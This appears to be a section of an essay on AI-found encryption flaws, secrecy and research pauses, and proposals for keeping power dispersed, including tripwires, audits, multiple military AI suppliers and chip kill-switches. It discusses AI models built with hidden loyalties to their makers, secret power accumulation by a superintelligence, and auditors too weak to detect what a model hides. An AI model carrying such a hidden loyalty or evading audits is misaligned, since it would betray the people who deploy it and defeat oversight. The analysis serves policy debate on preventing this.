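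The result is still an unusual concentration of knowledge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes it as "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government and companies working together. Officials may have had sound safety reasons in every case, but they could use the same power to hold back a company that displeased them without anyone outside knowing.

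Publication would not have spread this power evenly either. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the attack takes that much computing power, ordinary people could not use a published version, and it would mainly benefit other large states and companies. Ordinary users most need to know which codes to abandon, and the NSA's advice covers much of that.

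They have to take the rest on trust. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to check. The companies could prove they have one without revealing it, by recovering secret keys for test cases that outsiders supply. But this would not prove that the attack is too costly for wide use, which is what the public most wants to know. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the first warnings left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was.

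The safety case for secrecy will weaken as users switch to new codes, but the holders will still be able to read old recordings. A fixed publication date, which the companies have not announced, would therefore preserve most of the safety benefit while limiting the holders' advantage. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Changing the internet's codes takes much longer, but a deadline of a few years would follow the same principle.

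The reported pause in research is harder to justify as a way to disperse power. It applies to companies, but the NSA has its own codebreakers, who don't publish their work. Stopping research at three competing companies, then requiring security clearances for any further research, would leave more of the knowledge with one agency. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the possible rules also include limits on what commercial AI users can discover, which would hamper independent researchers who test codes to make them safer.

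The case for the pause is serious. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and China can't steal an attack that nobody has developed. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) supports letting the government decide and estimates that halting work at the top three companies gains between a few months and two years. But the pause also stops defenders from learning which codes will fail. Mowshowitz also thinks that a Chinese agency that found the attack first would use it quietly, perhaps to steal the American companies' models.

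Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) proposes a middle course of disclosing findings carefully without slowing research. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also think controls on research would harm national security. Their position is stronger than the case for a long pause, because better general AI makes codebreaking easier even if nobody works on it directly. A short pause to secure the existing findings is easier to defend than a long one.

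### Proposals to keep power dispersed

Open cryptographic research prevents any one power from being the only one to know that a code is weak, but it does little about robot armies or hidden loyalties. One commenter on *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* said that openness helps less if a secret community, such as the NSA, is large and rich enough not to need outside help. The post proposes a public database of formal proofs. This avoids the worst conflict between openness and safety, because it would help people build and check codes without requiring anyone to publish a working attack immediately.

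Gillis wants to make any attempt to accumulate power in secret dangerous. He suggests rewarding people who share discoveries and severely punishing anything that looks like a path to uncontested power. These "tripwires" need not be perfect, because even a modest risk of being caught might force a growing superintelligence to cooperate with others for a while, which would give them time to catch up.

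Gillis's argument about codes weakens his own proposal. If superintelligences can't uncover people's secrets, people will struggle to uncover a secret AI project. Tripwires can detect a large build-up of data centres but may miss a better algorithm running on existing chips. Gillis also wants a world without governments, which leaves it unclear who would punish a well-armed offender. A loose coalition might do it, but each member would prefer that someone else bear the burden.

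Cannon would keep the rule of law but spread authority more widely under it. His models are the separation of powers in the United States and the division between federal and state government, and he sees blockchains as experiments in extending them. He blames passive governance for the fraud that decentralised systems are said to attract, and argues that the remedy is decentralised regulation, though he admits that he doesn't know what the details would look like.

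Blockchains are a mixed precedent for using cryptography to limit power. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program's rules allowed the withdrawal, but most of Ethereum's users switched to new software that reversed it. This corrected an injustice, but it also showed that the people who write and run the software could override the code. In 2014 one group of Bitcoin miners briefly controlled more than half of that network's computing power, enough to block other people's transactions. A blockchain can record that parliament has dismissed a president, but it can make the robots leave the palace only if their makers built them to consult it.

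Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, concentrates on technology that favours defenders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he recommended speeding up work on vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains helped small communities govern themselves by making them hard to conquer. If technology made every town similarly hard to attack, people would have less need for a strong central power to protect them.

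Some technologies help both defenders and attackers. A missile shield protects a town, but it also lets an aggressor strike without fearing retaliation. Defensive tools may also arrive too late if AI improves very quickly. Buterin acknowledged the problem of speed in 2025 and suggested an emergency brake, in which large AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could shut down every chip at once, but not just one country's. The scheme depends on chips that their owners cannot modify, so the earlier problem of tampered hardware applies here too.

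Outside scrutiny of AI companies addresses Forethought's three routes most directly. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, logs of how insiders use powerful models, and rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that armies buy from several independent AI developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built in a hidden loyalty to its own leader. An army with one supplier then has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its robots. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 19 per cent, but the chance that three or more are disloyal is only about 0.05 per cent, and the disloyal suppliers would still have to agree on whom to put in power.

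Auditors with weaker AI than the company they inspect may miss what it has hidden, and every outsider with access to a model is another person who might steal it. A determined leader could also abolish the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards adopted early could remove those chances. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept safeguards now, since none of them knows who will be able to stage a coup later.

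Audits and multiple suppliers seem the most useful of these proposals against the routes Forethought describes, because they take effect before anyone controls an overwhelming force. But they require a state strong enough to impose them on AI companies, and that state needs oversight too. For the same reason, Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

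### The case for a central authority

All these proposals assume that dispersed power is safer. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that dispersed power might be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is nuclear weapons, which need rare materials that governments can guard. If people could have made them at home from glass, metal and a battery, a few angry individuals might have destroyed most cities.

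The danger grows with the number of people who can use such a technology. Suppose each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a strong authority would stop 99 per cent of attempts.

| People able to do it | Chance of catastrophe in ten years, no authority | With the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

If the authority has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny in those ten years, and that would be as bad as the catastrophe, then the authority is worth having in the last two rows but not in the first. The dispute is therefore largely about how many people will be able to do irreparable harm and how well anyone can restrain the authority.

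If the argument against domination were sound in its broadest form, it would rule out this protector as well as the tyrant, because people building a weapon could hide their plans just as dissidents could. But Bostrom's most extreme proposal would get around encryption by monitoring the endpoints. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would look for signs of weapon-making, and officials would intervene when it found any. Bostrom recognised that such a system could also strengthen a tyranny. Gillis objects that a state able to stop all dangerous inventions could also stop every invention that might have weakened it, and could survive even after it stopped serving anyone.

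A narrower authority might reduce the danger without concentrating as much power. International inspectors already monitor nuclear materials without listening to private conversations, and governments could require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders. Such controls work only if a weapon needs an input that few suppliers make. Buterin's approach could help where no such input exists, since better vaccines and air filters would leave fewer technologies able to destroy civilization.

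Some people want a singleton for reasons beyond protection. One commenter on *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* expected most worlds without one to be disastrous, and thought a friendly AI singleton was the only outcome likely to be worthwhile. Another feared that endless competition would force every power to put growth and survival ahead of everything people value, until the competitors had used up the resources of space. A good singleton could end that competition.

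A third commenter replied that a singleton whose goals were almost right could make a world that is very bad for people. Hidden loyalties strengthen this objection, because if auditors can't tell whether a model secretly serves its maker, they can't tell whether a proposed singleton is as well-intentioned as it appears, and a mistake would be permanent. An authority that others can still overrule or dismantle is not a singleton, and its intentions don't have to be verified as strictly.
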